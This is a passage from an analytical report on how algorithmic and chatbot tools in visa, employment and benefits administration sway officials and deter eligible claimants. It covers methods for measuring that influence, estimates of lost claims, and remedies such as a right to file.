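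A new chief inspector, David Neal, examined CARS at Croydon and Liverpool. In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), one Home Office manager compares CARS favourably with the old tool, under which "red was refuse and green was issue". This is one person's summary, and the figures show that it exaggerates, but it is still rather different from what the department had told Bolt.

The inspectors read 100 applications and found no evidence in 81 of them that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that she had taken the sorting into account. Officers explained that this was standard wording they were expected to use, and several said they never looked at the result.

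That is mildly reassuring, but reading files can't show whether the label influences officers. An officer who is influenced by a label may not know it, and her notes will give the reasons she believes she had. A senior officer can also infer the label without looking at the result, because her queue consists of complex cases. The Home Office could find out how much the label matters only by giving different officers the same application with different labels.

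Neal did find practical effects. A junior officer who thought an application was too difficult could pass it to a more senior officer, but it then didn't count towards her daily target of 40 to 50 applications. The applicant also waited longer. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, 66% of those that a junior officer had passed on took more than 15 working days, compared with 48% of the complex ones and 7.5% of the non-complex ones.

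Staff had also added their own sorting rules. At one office, they ignored "non-complex" results from certain application centres abroad and sent those cases to senior officers. Another rule, also at one office, sent first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, which official policy did not require. A test of a tool's influence should therefore cover what staff do with the output, including any unofficial rules they apply.

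The Home Office (2023) said it had already carried out four of Neal's five recommendations, and its staff guidance, *Complexity Application Routing Solution Visits* (2023), replaced the "interim" rules from 25 April that year. According to *An inspection of overstayers*, which covers March to October 2025, the department still maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool.

### Polish job centres

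In May 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer scored each person on 24 items, including age, education, reasons for looking for work and willingness to travel. The profile determined what help a job centre could offer. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, and many of them got little or no help.

Counsellors could change a profile if they thought it was wrong. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Automation bias, here a belief that the computer was objective, was only one of the reasons they rarely did. Others included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors.

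It's hard to believe that a questionnaire was right about 99.4% of the unemployed, so the figure is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how many profiles the counsellors would have changed if they had been free to. The counsellors also asked many of the questions themselves and entered the answers. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could get it by interpreting an answer generously, without recording any disagreement. The official rate of changes could therefore understate both how much the counsellors decided and how much of their own judgement they gave up.

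Poland's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that the government should have put the profiling criteria in legislation instead of a ministerial regulation, and the government dropped the system the following year.

### The same files with different labels

An agreement rate leaves out what officials would have done with a different label, but an office can find this out by testing.

Suppose a benefits office takes 200 closed files that its tool had labelled red. It removes the old decisions and gives each file to two caseworkers who work separately. One sees a red label and the other sees a green one. The caseworkers refuse 80 files (40%) when the label is red and 30 (15%) when it is green. The files are the same, so the label accounts for the difference of 50 refusals, or 25 percentage points.

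The same office's ordinary records would overstate the label's effect. Suppose that in daily work the office refuses 40% of its red files and 5% of its green ones, a gap of 35 percentage points. The experiment shows that if the red files had carried green labels, caseworkers would have refused 15% of them. So 25 of the 35 points come from the label, and the other 10 come from real differences between the files.

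Suppose two other offices each refuse 95% of the files labelled red. If the same files were labelled green, the first office would still refuse 93% and the second would refuse 30%. The offices have the same agreement rate, but the label makes almost no difference in the first and determines the result for nearly two-thirds of applicants in the second. The German banks in SCHUFA, which refused almost everyone with a poor score, could have resembled either office.

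Adding a third group of caseworkers who see no label would show how much each colour changes the refusal rate. If this group refuses 20% of the files, the red label raises the rate by 20 percentage points and the green label lowers it by five.

If all 200 people were eligible, all 50 extra refusals are mistakes. If some were not, the red label may have prompted caseworkers to notice something they would otherwise have missed.

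### Officials who went against the machine

Experiments with public officials give less evidence of automation bias than the cockpit studies do. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about fictional teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment (605 people), those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than the others. The second (904 people) and third (1,345 civil servants) gave the same result.

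This is good evidence that people don't defer to a machine merely because it is a machine. But the study compared the machine's advice with a human expert's, which people might also follow too readily. If a red label raised the refusal rate by 25 percentage points whether it came from a computer or a senior colleague, this design would detect no automation bias, even though the computer's label still led officials to refuse more applicants.

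The second experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, and the effect of a scandal may fade. For an agency, selective adherence means that a label may have little influence on average and still hurt one group.

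The strongest contrary evidence comes from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the information behind the scores, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault to compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones.

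Screeners made different decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. They didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even of the highest scores, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval.

The screeners had heard or read what the caller said, and could look up the family's records themselves. A caseworker with only a one-page summary and a red flag has much less information to check the tool against. The Allegheny case therefore shows that people can catch a tool's mistakes, and gives a fairly good idea of what they need to do it. It also shows that requiring approval doesn't always stop people from disagreeing, though it can't show how many more would have disagreed without the requirement.

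### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Newer tools give staff a suggested answer in words. *LLMs in social services*, the source of the 770 test questions mentioned earlier, also reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 125 caseworkers at charities in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 hard questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question.

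The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were right, from 53% for the worst version of the chatbot to 100% for the best. This is close to the swapped-label test, because one caseworker could see a right suggestion and another a wrong one for the same question.

Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right on their own and 70% with a chatbot's suggestions, but wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. That figure is based on only four questions, but it means that caseworkers were giving up correct answers they would otherwise have reached.

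Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Even when all the chatbot's suggestions were right, they answered only 65% of the hardest questions correctly. The researchers call this an "underreliance plateau", because improving the chatbot beyond a certain point did little to help them. As a group, the caseworkers therefore trusted the chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others.

Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between more accurate and less accurate chatbots. An agency that monitored only agreement would have seen similar rates for a chatbot that was always right and one that was wrong nearly half the time.

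The caseworkers were taking a test, with no client in front of them and no access to a policy manual. Over a third failed an attention check, although excluding them didn't change the overall pattern. An official who has to sign a refusal may be more careful than they were, but may also be more rushed.

A tool can lose influence because people stop using it. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's evaluation of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. An agency should record how often staff open a tool before crediting or blaming it for their decisions.

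*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of tool, which the team built to help unemployment officials in Colorado write follow-up questions. Officials send these questions to a worker and her former employer when the two disagree about why she left. The tool suggests topics and drafts the questions. Eight officials used it on past claims in some weeks and worked without it in others, and six reviewers compared the results without knowing which were produced with the tool.

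All eight officials called the tool useful, but the reviewers found no clear difference in quality, and the tool saved an average of only four seconds per claim. It also lengthened the questionnaires from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which means a little more work for the people answering them.

Comparing the tool only with officials' past work would have made it look like a success. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent on the same claims, by 54% to 31%. However, they also preferred what officials wrote without help during the trial to those original questions, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a study. Either way, an agency needs a comparison group working without the tool at the same time.

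The two officials who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed did write better questions with it. Two people are too few to rely on, but a tool may plausibly influence weaker or newer staff more. An office should therefore check results separately for new and experienced staff.

### Hidden labels, swapped labels and thresholds

An office can measure a label's influence in three main ways:

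| Method | What the office does | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | Leaves the label off a random share of live files | The effect of having a label at all | Staff may guess the label from the queue or the deadline |
| Swapped labels | Gives officials identical test files with different labels | The effect of red compared with green | Officials may take more care in a test |
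| Threshold | Compares real files that scored just above and just below the cut-off | The effect of crossing the line in ordinary work | It covers only borderline files |

Hiding labels is the most realistic test, because staff make real decisions with real deadlines. It is also fairly easy to justify, since every applicant still gets an official's full decision. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a trial of this sort in Colorado, where child protection workers saw a risk score for some families, chosen at random, and not for others. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. A tool's influence on staff can be good, and an office that assumed otherwise and removed this score would have done harm.

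As an exception, the office should keep showing staff any labels that protect people, such as one that marks a household with no money for food.

Swapping labels gives the clearest answer, but the office must use closed or invented files, because a false red label on a live claim could cost someone her food money. To keep officials from treating the test as an exam, the office can mix these files into the ordinary queue, after telling everyone that it does this from time to time. Airports similarly test X-ray staff by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. Someone at the office has to make sure that no letters go out for the test files and that the files don't count against anyone's target.

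The method can also separate automation bias from the other causes. Suppose the office in the invented example repeats its test with twice as much time per file, and caseworkers refuse 28% of the files labelled red and 18% of those labelled green. The label's effect has fallen from 25 points to 10, so most of it came from time pressure. The office could then run the test again without the rule that a manager must approve any disagreement. To look for selective adherence, it can also vary the name or nationality on the file and see whether a red label adds more refusals for some people than for others.

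The threshold method needs no experiment. If a tool flags every file that scores 70 or more, files scoring 69 and 70 are nearly the same, but only the second is flagged. If caseworkers refuse 22% of the files just below the line and 34% of those just above it, the flag probably raises the refusal rate there by about 12 percentage points. An outside auditor can work this out from past records if the agency has kept the scores.

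The comparison fails if staff can move a file across the cut-off. In Poland, a counsellor could have pushed someone into a better profile by recording an answer generously. The people just above and just below the cut-off would then have differed in how much their counsellors wanted to help them. An unusual number of files on one side of the cut-off is a warning sign.

The method also measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the threshold. When a visa application was rated amber instead of green, the officer saw a different colour, had twice as long to read the application and was more likely to ring the employer. The combined effect is what matters to the applicant, but a manager can't tell from it whether to change the colour, the time allowed or the checks.

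Large effects can be detected with far fewer files than small ones. By the formula used earlier for the trial of wordings, an office needs about 50 files in each group to detect a difference between 15% and 40%, and about 1,100 in each to detect one between 20% and 25%. The files should be spread over as many officials as possible, because 1,100 decisions by three people would mostly reflect the habits of those three.

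## Estimating how many claims were lost, and whose

An agency that has tested its tool knows roughly how often the tool gives eligible people a wrong answer, and perhaps how people react. Ministers, courts and the people affected will also want to know how many claims were never made because of the tool. The agency can't look that number up, because people who never apply aren't counted in refusals, appeals or complaints.

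### Outcomes nobody sees

Statisticians call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem. A label here is the true outcome used to check a prediction. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so the cases with known outcomes are the ones the judge picked, not a random sample.

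D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. If an AI system would have rejected a borrower whom the human loan officers had approved, he could check whether that borrower had repaid the loan. He could not check the system's judgment on applicants it would have approved but the officers had turned down, because those applicants never received a loan.

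A benefits office is in a similar position, because it normally finds out whether someone qualifies only after she applies. Suppose a chatbot discourages 1,000 people, 100 of them apply anyway, and caseworkers find that 30 of those qualify. From its records alone, the office can say only that between 30 and 930 of the 1,000 were eligible, depending on how many of the 900 who didn't apply would have qualified. It can't assume that the 30% rate holds for all 1,000, because the people who ignored the chatbot may have had good reasons to.

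In one respect, missing outcomes are easier to estimate for benefits than for loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that only occur if the answer is yes. Loan repayment is the second kind, because it can't happen unless the loan is made. Carol's eligibility for SNAP is the first kind, because it doesn't depend on whether she applies, and a researcher can establish it by asking about her age, rent, pay and prescriptions. If the office interviewed a random 90 of the 900 and found 27 eligible, it could estimate that about 270 of the 900 were, give or take about 85.

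### The formula

Once an agency has figures like these, it can estimate its lost claims:

lost claims = users × share eligible × share of those wrongly told "not eligible" × (share not applying after the wrong answer − share who would not have applied anyway)

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot in a year and 40% of them, or 4,000, are eligible. The chatbot wrongly tells 10% of those, or 400 people, that they are ineligible. Of the 400, 70% don't apply, but 25% wouldn't have applied anyway.

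10,000 × 0.40 × 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 180

The final subtraction is easy to forget. Without it, the estimate would be 280, and the agency could fairly object that it was being blamed for people who had never meant to claim.

If the agency fills in the last share from national take-up figures, it will probably set it too high. About half of eligible older people don't get SNAP, and putting 50% into the formula would cut the estimate to 80. But many of those people have never thought about the benefit, whereas someone who has opened a benefits chatbot is paying attention. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) tried to separate eligible households that weren't paying attention to WIC, a US food programme for mothers and young children, from those that had decided against it. Among households not already enrolled, inattention was the main barrier.

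Suppose the same chatbot also gives the other 3,600 eligible users the right answer, which raises the share of them who apply from 75% to 80%.

| Eligible users | Number | Would apply without the tool | Apply with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly advised | 3,600 | 2,700 | 2,880 |
| Wrongly told "not eligible" | 400 | 300 | 120 |
| All | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The chatbot brings in 180 people and turns away 180 others, so total applications from eligible people stay at 3,000. An unchanged total is therefore not evidence that the tool is harmless. An increase wouldn't be evidence either, since applications would also go up if the tool brought in 280 people and turned away 180.

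As with the counterfactual test, the result depends on the comparison. The figure of 180 compares the wrong answer with having no tool. Compared with a right answer, after which 80% apply, the wrong answer loses 400 × (0.70 − 0.20), or 200 claims. The agency should state which comparison it used.

### Giving a range

None of these inputs will be exact, except perhaps the number of users. In the last column, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

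| Input | Low | Middle | High | Lost claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share eligible | 30% | 40% | 50% | 135 to 225 |
| Share wrongly told "not eligible" | 5% | 10% | 15% | 90 to 270 |
| Share not applying after the wrong answer | 60% | 70% | 80% | 140 to 220 |
| Share who would not have applied anyway | 15% | 25% | 35% | 220 to 140 |

If all four inputs err in the direction that makes the total smaller, the agency lost about 38 claims. If they all err the other way, it lost about 488. The true number is unlikely to be at either end, because that would take four errors in the same direction. If the agency trusts its lower figures, it could reasonably report that it probably lost between 90 and 270 claims, and certainly more than zero.

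In this example the error rate matters most, and it is also the easiest input to improve, because the agency can run more test households through the tool without having to find or contact claimants. But the agency has to weight the results by who uses the tool, because a mistake about students' wages will affect few households in a census sample but many users if schools hand out the link.

The last input is the hardest to get right. People who qualify through an exception, as Carol does, may have already doubted that they qualified before they asked. If 45% of the wrongly rejected users would not have applied anyway, the estimate drops from 180 to 100. That share can be estimated by comparing them with similar people who didn't use the tool. Indiana once provided such a comparison by accident, on a very large scale.

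### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to handle applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash benefit for poor families with children. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. People were expected to apply online or by phone, and callers got a different operator each time.

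The state kept the final say on eligibility, so IBM's formal role was only to assist. But one missing document could be enough for a denial, and the denial letters didn't explain what was wrong. By early 2009 the backlog of unprocessed and lost documents had reached nearly 283,000. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended premature denials to make their work look on time.

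The system started in 12 counties in October 2007, spread to 27 more in March 2008 and reached another 20 that May. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties automated, and ended the contract that December. The other counties kept their local caseworkers throughout. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used these counties as a comparison group. They left out the two largest because no automated county resembled them.

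The estimate needed a comparison group because a recession was under way and more people were applying for help everywhere. Suppose SNAP enrolment goes from 2,000 to 2,040 in the automated counties and from 2,000 to 2,400 in the others. The automated counties are then 360 people, or 15%, short of the 2,400 they would have reached if they had followed the others, even though their own enrolment rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

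This comparison assumes that enrolment in both groups of counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. The evidence for that is strong. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had followed almost parallel paths for 18 years, and unemployment in both continued on similar paths afterwards. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle, hardly changed. Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for elderly and disabled people on low incomes, did see a slight fall in enrolment, although IBM didn't handle that either. Wu and Meyer suggest that applicants were no longer hearing about it from caseworkers, but some other difference between the counties could also explain the fall.

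The first column of figures compares enrolment with that in the other counties one year after the switch. The remaining columns give the usual monthly flow and how much it changed, on average, over three years.

| Programme | Enrolment after a year | Joining each month, per 10,000 people not enrolled | Leaving each month, per 10,000 people enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 15% lower | 85, down by 5.5 | 590, up by 74 |
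| TANF | 24% lower | 18, down by 2.9 | 1,104, up by 105 |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 52, down by 3.6 | 297, up by 4 |

The number of new recipients fell by a similar amount in all three programmes, but the programmes differed in how many people left. The rise in people leaving Medicaid was small enough to be chance, while in SNAP it was large and clear. The estimate for TANF as a whole is less certain, but it is clear for TANF families with an adult in the case.

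TANF recipients had to prove their eligibility again every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. To check that this explained the difference between programmes, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been getting all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by about 10%, their SNAP enrolment by 4.5% and their Medicaid enrolment by 0.5%. These were the same people dealing with the same call centres, so the difference must come mostly from how often each programme made them go through the process. An agency that monitors only new applications would miss most of these losses.

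Some of the damage seems to have outlasted the system. Four years after Indiana ended the contract, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the formerly automated counties than in the others. The WIC study offers a plausible reason: households that stay enrolled are also less likely to stop paying attention to the programme later. However, the Medicaid results are no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allow for whole regions of Indiana having switched at once. Four years on, the SNAP gap had shrunk to 3%, which could be chance, and the TANF gap eventually closed.

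The often-quoted 15% fall in SNAP counts everyone missing from the rolls, including people who didn't qualify, so it isn't an estimate of lost claims. SNAP overpayments in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that some of the missing people had probably been ineligible. The figure also reflects everything IBM changed, including the phone queues and lost paperwork, so a chatbot used alongside a working local office would presumably do much less harm.

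### When the local office closes

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) comes closer to showing whether the missing people were eligible. It examines 118 Social Security field offices that had closed since 2000. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, but examiners elsewhere make the medical decisions. Closing an office, much like using a bad advisory tool, therefore takes away advice and assistance without changing anyone's eligibility.

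Areas that lose an office may differ from areas that keep one, so Deshpande and Li compared each area that lost its office with areas that lost theirs more than two years later. After a closure, disability applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who went on to get benefits fell by 16%.

Approvals fell by a larger proportion than applications, so we can infer something about the missing applicants without being able to identify them. In an average postcode, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals each quarter. If the closure changed only who applied, roughly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about 55% of applications in the comparison areas. Some of the lost approvals may instead have been for people who applied but filled in the forms badly because they had no help. In either case, eligible people lost benefits because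 an office closed, even though that office did not decide claims.

Any agency can run this check on its own figures by dividing the change in approvals by the change in applications:

(1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.93

A result below 1 means that the share of applications approved has fallen, and that the people who dropped out were more likely to qualify than those who stayed. A result above 1 doesn't rule out that eligible people dropped out too. If a tool deters 100 ineligible people and 20 eligible ones, the approval rate will usually rise even though the 20 eligible people have lost their money.

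The closures reduced applications by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Applications fell by only about 3% among the most severely disabled, and by about 5% among people whom the programme would never have accepted. The biggest fall, 34%, was among people whom examiners typically refuse at first and accept on appeal. These applicants are a little like Carol, in that they qualify but not obviously. A discouraging reply from a chatbot would probably affect the same sort of person.

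Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications after office closures to crowding at neighbouring offices, where applications from local people also fell, and only 4% to longer drives. A chatbot that pushes more callers onto a phone line could likewise reduce claims among people who have never used the chatbot.

### The case for hurdles

Economists have a respectable argument that some hurdles are useful. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives the classic version, and Eyal and Herlitz repeat a small example. Suppose a benefit would add 100 units of wellbeing for one eligible person and only 10 for another. If the waiting and form-filling needed to claim it reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the first will still claim but the second won't. The money then goes to the person who needs it more, without the government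 having to investigate either of them.

The argument holds only if the hurdle is no harder for people in greater need. A queue may well put off a busy person with a good salary, but a complicated form may put off someone who is ill, exhausted or reads poorly, and who may need the money most. Deshpande and Li show that the same economic model gives the opposite result if the hurdle takes mental effort instead of time.

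Evidence from Indiana supports both sides. People who still managed to join SNAP after automation had incomes about 9% lower than new recipients would otherwise have had, and they qualified for benefits about 8% higher. So the people who failed to get in were, on average, less needy, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. But the system was also removing needier people than usual at renewal. Those who dropped out of SNAP had incomes about 8% lower than usual, and more of them had disabilities.

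To explain this, Wu and Meyer suppose that hurdles put off both the least needy, who are common among first-time applicants, and the neediest, who are common among people who have to renew. That would account for the Pennsylvania letter trial, where easier applications brought in less needy people. It also fits *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021), which studied SNAP recipients whose renewal interviews fell at different times. Those with later interviews had less time to rebook a missed one and were 22% less likely to renew. The people who lost SNAP because of a later interview were as needy as the average participant. Most soon returned, but a quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year.

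The office closures fit this pattern less well, because they made it harder to apply in the first place, and that put off people who qualified and had little education. Applying for disability benefits takes extensive paperwork and medical records, so perhaps the closures were more like the difficult form than the queue. It would be rash to assume that hurdles at the first application are generally harmless.

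One problem with using this argument to defend a tool is that less needy people can still be eligible. Carol has a job and a pension and is better off than many people on SNAP, but the law still entitles her to it. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, but the result reverses if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving. Legislators are supposed to decide who deserves help, and the people who write a chatbot's instructions have no authority to change that decision.

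The economists' argument for hurdles also can't justify a false "not eligible", though it might justify a long form. A queue lets people show how much they need the help by putting up with the wait. Someone who reads that she doesn't qualify believes there is nothing to queue for, so she will leave whether the benefit is worth 10 units to her or 100.

### Comparing groups when records are thin

A tool's average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 eligible users from before are over 60. If the chatbot wrongly rejects 28% of the older users and 4% of the younger ones, it still wrongly rejects 400 people in total.

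| Eligible users | Wrongly rejected | Lost claims | Extra claims from good advice | Change in applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 (1,000) | 280 | 126 | 36 | 750 to 660 |
| Others (3,000) | 120 | 54 | 144 | 2,250 to 2,340 |
| All (4,000) | 400 | 180 | 180 | 3,000 to 3,000 |

Older people are a quarter of the eligible users but account for 70% of the lost claims. Total applications stayed flat because older people filed 90 fewer and everyone else filed 90 more. Application forms usually ask for a date of birth, so an agency could spot this pattern in records it already has.

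The agency often won't know who was eligible. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that the agency can still compare how often each group gets a favourable answer, because that comparison needs no information about true outcomes. But equal rates can mislead. Suppose the tool tells half of its English-speaking users and half of its Spanish-speaking users that they may qualify. If a survey suggests that 50% of the English speakers and 70% of the Spanish speakers are eligible, then at least 20 in every 100 Spanish speakers got a false "not eligible". These figures don't show that the tool treats English speakers well, since it might be telling the wrong half that they may qualify.

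The agency could also train a model to predict which people who never applied were eligible, and use its predictions in place of the missing facts. This is risky because the training data would come from people who did apply. If older people with high medical bills rarely get as far as applying, the data will include few of them, and the model may repeat the original mistake. It would be safer to use the model to choose whom to interview.

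An agency that has no data on individuals can compare places instead. *Closing the SNAP Gap* (2025) identifies US postcodes that are in the top 30% for family poverty but the bottom 10% for SNAP participation, and finds that vehicle access and education level help predict which postcodes these are. The list is a good guide to where to send outreach workers. It doesn't show that a tool caused the gap, which may be decades old, so an agency should look for postcodes where participation dropped after the tool was introduced.

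Small groups also need large samples. If an agency interviews 30 Vietnamese speakers and finds that the tool misled 6 of them, its best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The agency would do better to sample small groups at a higher rate than large ones.

### What each kind of study can show

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a prediction tool is a change of policy, and that people should judge it by its effect on decisions and outcomes, not only by the tool's accuracy. An agency has three main ways to measure that effect on claims.

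| Design | What the agency does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Introduces the tool in some areas before others | The net effect on claims in a whole area, including people who never used the tool | Small effects, or which feature caused them |
| Randomised access | Gives the tool to a random share of visitors | The net effect on the people who visit | Effects on people outside the trial |
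| Linked survey | Works out who is eligible in a survey, then looks them up in benefit records | How many eligible people go without, and who they are | Why they go without |

A staged rollout suits a change as big as Indiana's but is much less useful for a chatbot. If a chatbot prevents 180 claims in a state that receives 60,000 applications a year, the total falls by 0.3%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. An agency that stages its rollout should choose the first areas by lottery. Indiana avoided its most populous counties at first, which may have been prudent, but meant that the automated counties were poorer and more rural than the rest. The agency should also avoid launching anything else at the same time. As Liu and colleagues note, such tools often arrive with other reforms, and then nobody can tell which of them had the effect.

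Randomised access gives clearer evidence about a chatbot. The chatbot should first pass an audit of its answers. Half the visitors then get the chatbot and half get a plain page with the application form and a phone number, and the agency later checks who applied. The comparison is reliable only if what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, so it would be distorted if chatbot users filled up the phone line that the others were trying to ring. The trial also measures the effect of offering a tool, which may be nothing if people ignore it. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers mostly disregarded a computer's suggestions about which programme would best help a jobseeker.

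Randomised trials can partly overcome the selective labels problem when officials make the decisions. D'Amour explains that comparing officials with and without an AI tool can measure the difference in their errors, even though nobody sees the outcomes of the cases they turn down. For a system that would decide alone, the same trial gives only a range of possible values. An agency that has tested a tool as an aid to caseworkers therefore can't use the result as proof that the tool could replace them.

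Of these designs, only a linked survey can identify eligible people who never approached the service. The agency should take income and household details from the survey but use its own records to establish who gets benefits, because people often misreport benefits to interviewers. The survey may not cover everything the rules depend on, such as Carol's prescription costs, so some people will be wrongly classified as eligible or ineligible.

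The first two designs measure only the net effect. In the invented example, the chatbot gains 180 claims and loses 180, so even a perfect staged rollout or trial would show no effect. The agency can avoid this by deciding before it starts which groups to analyze separately. The audit of answers will suggest which ones. If the audit shows that the tool gets the age exemption wrong, the trial should compare people over 60 who have the chatbot with people over 60 who don't. In the example, 75% of eligible older people would apply without the chatbot and 66% with it. By the formula used earlier for the trial of wordings, the agency would need about 400 eligible older people with the chatbot and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

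## Repairing the service and compensating people turned away

An agency that has estimated its lost claims needs to stop losing more and help the people it has already turned away. The repairs below are listed from strongest to weakest. The strongest protect Carol even if the tool gives her a wrong answer and nobody notices.

### A right to file, whatever the tool says

A false "not eligible" does far less harm if Carol can file anyway, on the same screen, in under a minute. SNAP's rules already come close to requiring this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing* (2018), anyone may file an application with only a name, an address and a signature on the day she first contacts a SNAP office. The office must tell her that she doesn't need an interview first. Staff must also encourage her to file that day if she shows interest in SNAP or mentions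 concerns that suggest she is short of food.

Under these rules, a state may accept a click on a "Submit" button or a recorded "yes" on the phone as a signature, so an agency could put a name box, an address box and a button under every answer its chatbot gives about eligibility. Carol would secure her payment date before anyone worked out whether her prescription costs bring her under the limit.

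However, the duty to encourage applies when someone makes contact "in person or by telephone", so the drafters evidently had offices and phone calls in mind. If Carol says her food money is running out, a SNAP office's phone agent probably ought to offer her an application, but a web chatbot that receives the same words may not have to. And after the Missouri litigation, she couldn't sue in Missouri to enforce her right to file on the first day. Building the boxes into the tool is therefore safer than relying on the rule.

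The drawback is more applications, each of which needs an interview and a decision. An agency can reduce this work by letting people reserve a filing date before they commit to a full application, as Social Security does. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Use of date of written statement as filing date* (2025), a signed letter showing that someone intends to claim benefits can set the filing date of a later application. Even a hospital admission form can do so if the hospital sends it on, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

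### No final "not eligible" from an advisory tool

A tool should be free to tell someone that she probably doesn't qualify, but that answer shouldn't be final. *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023), from the Social Security Administration's staff manual, describes a man who has earned over $95,000 so far this year but didn't work for two months. An employee tells him that his earnings are too high for benefits, and he doesn't apply. The manual counts this as misinformation because the employee never mentioned the "grace year", a rule under which he might have been paid for the months without work. Most people would have thought $95,000 was clearly too much, and a chatbot would probably give the same answer.

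A discouraging reply should therefore give its reason and list any unchecked exceptions, with the filing boxes underneath. This makes the tool less useful to people who don't qualify, because they get a hedged answer when they want a definite one. The agency can give a firmer answer if the tool has asked for every relevant fact and coded rules have determined the result.

### Forwarding claims that land in the wrong place

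Germany has the better rule for misrouted claims. Every social benefits agency and municipality must accept a claim for any social benefit, as must German embassies if the claimant is abroad. According to *§ 16 SGB I Antragstellung* (2019), guidance from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, Germany's federal employment agency, an office that receives a claim meant for another must pass it on without delay. If the second office is also the wrong one, it must pass the claim on again. The date the first office received the claim counts for every deadline.

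The SNAP rule is weaker. An office that receives an application meant for another office in the same area must offer to forward it that day or the next, but the application doesn't count as filed until the right office has it. States can choose to count the date any SNAP office receives it. Connecticut goes further and counts the date a Social Security office receives the form, according to Connecticut DSS's *Application Process*.

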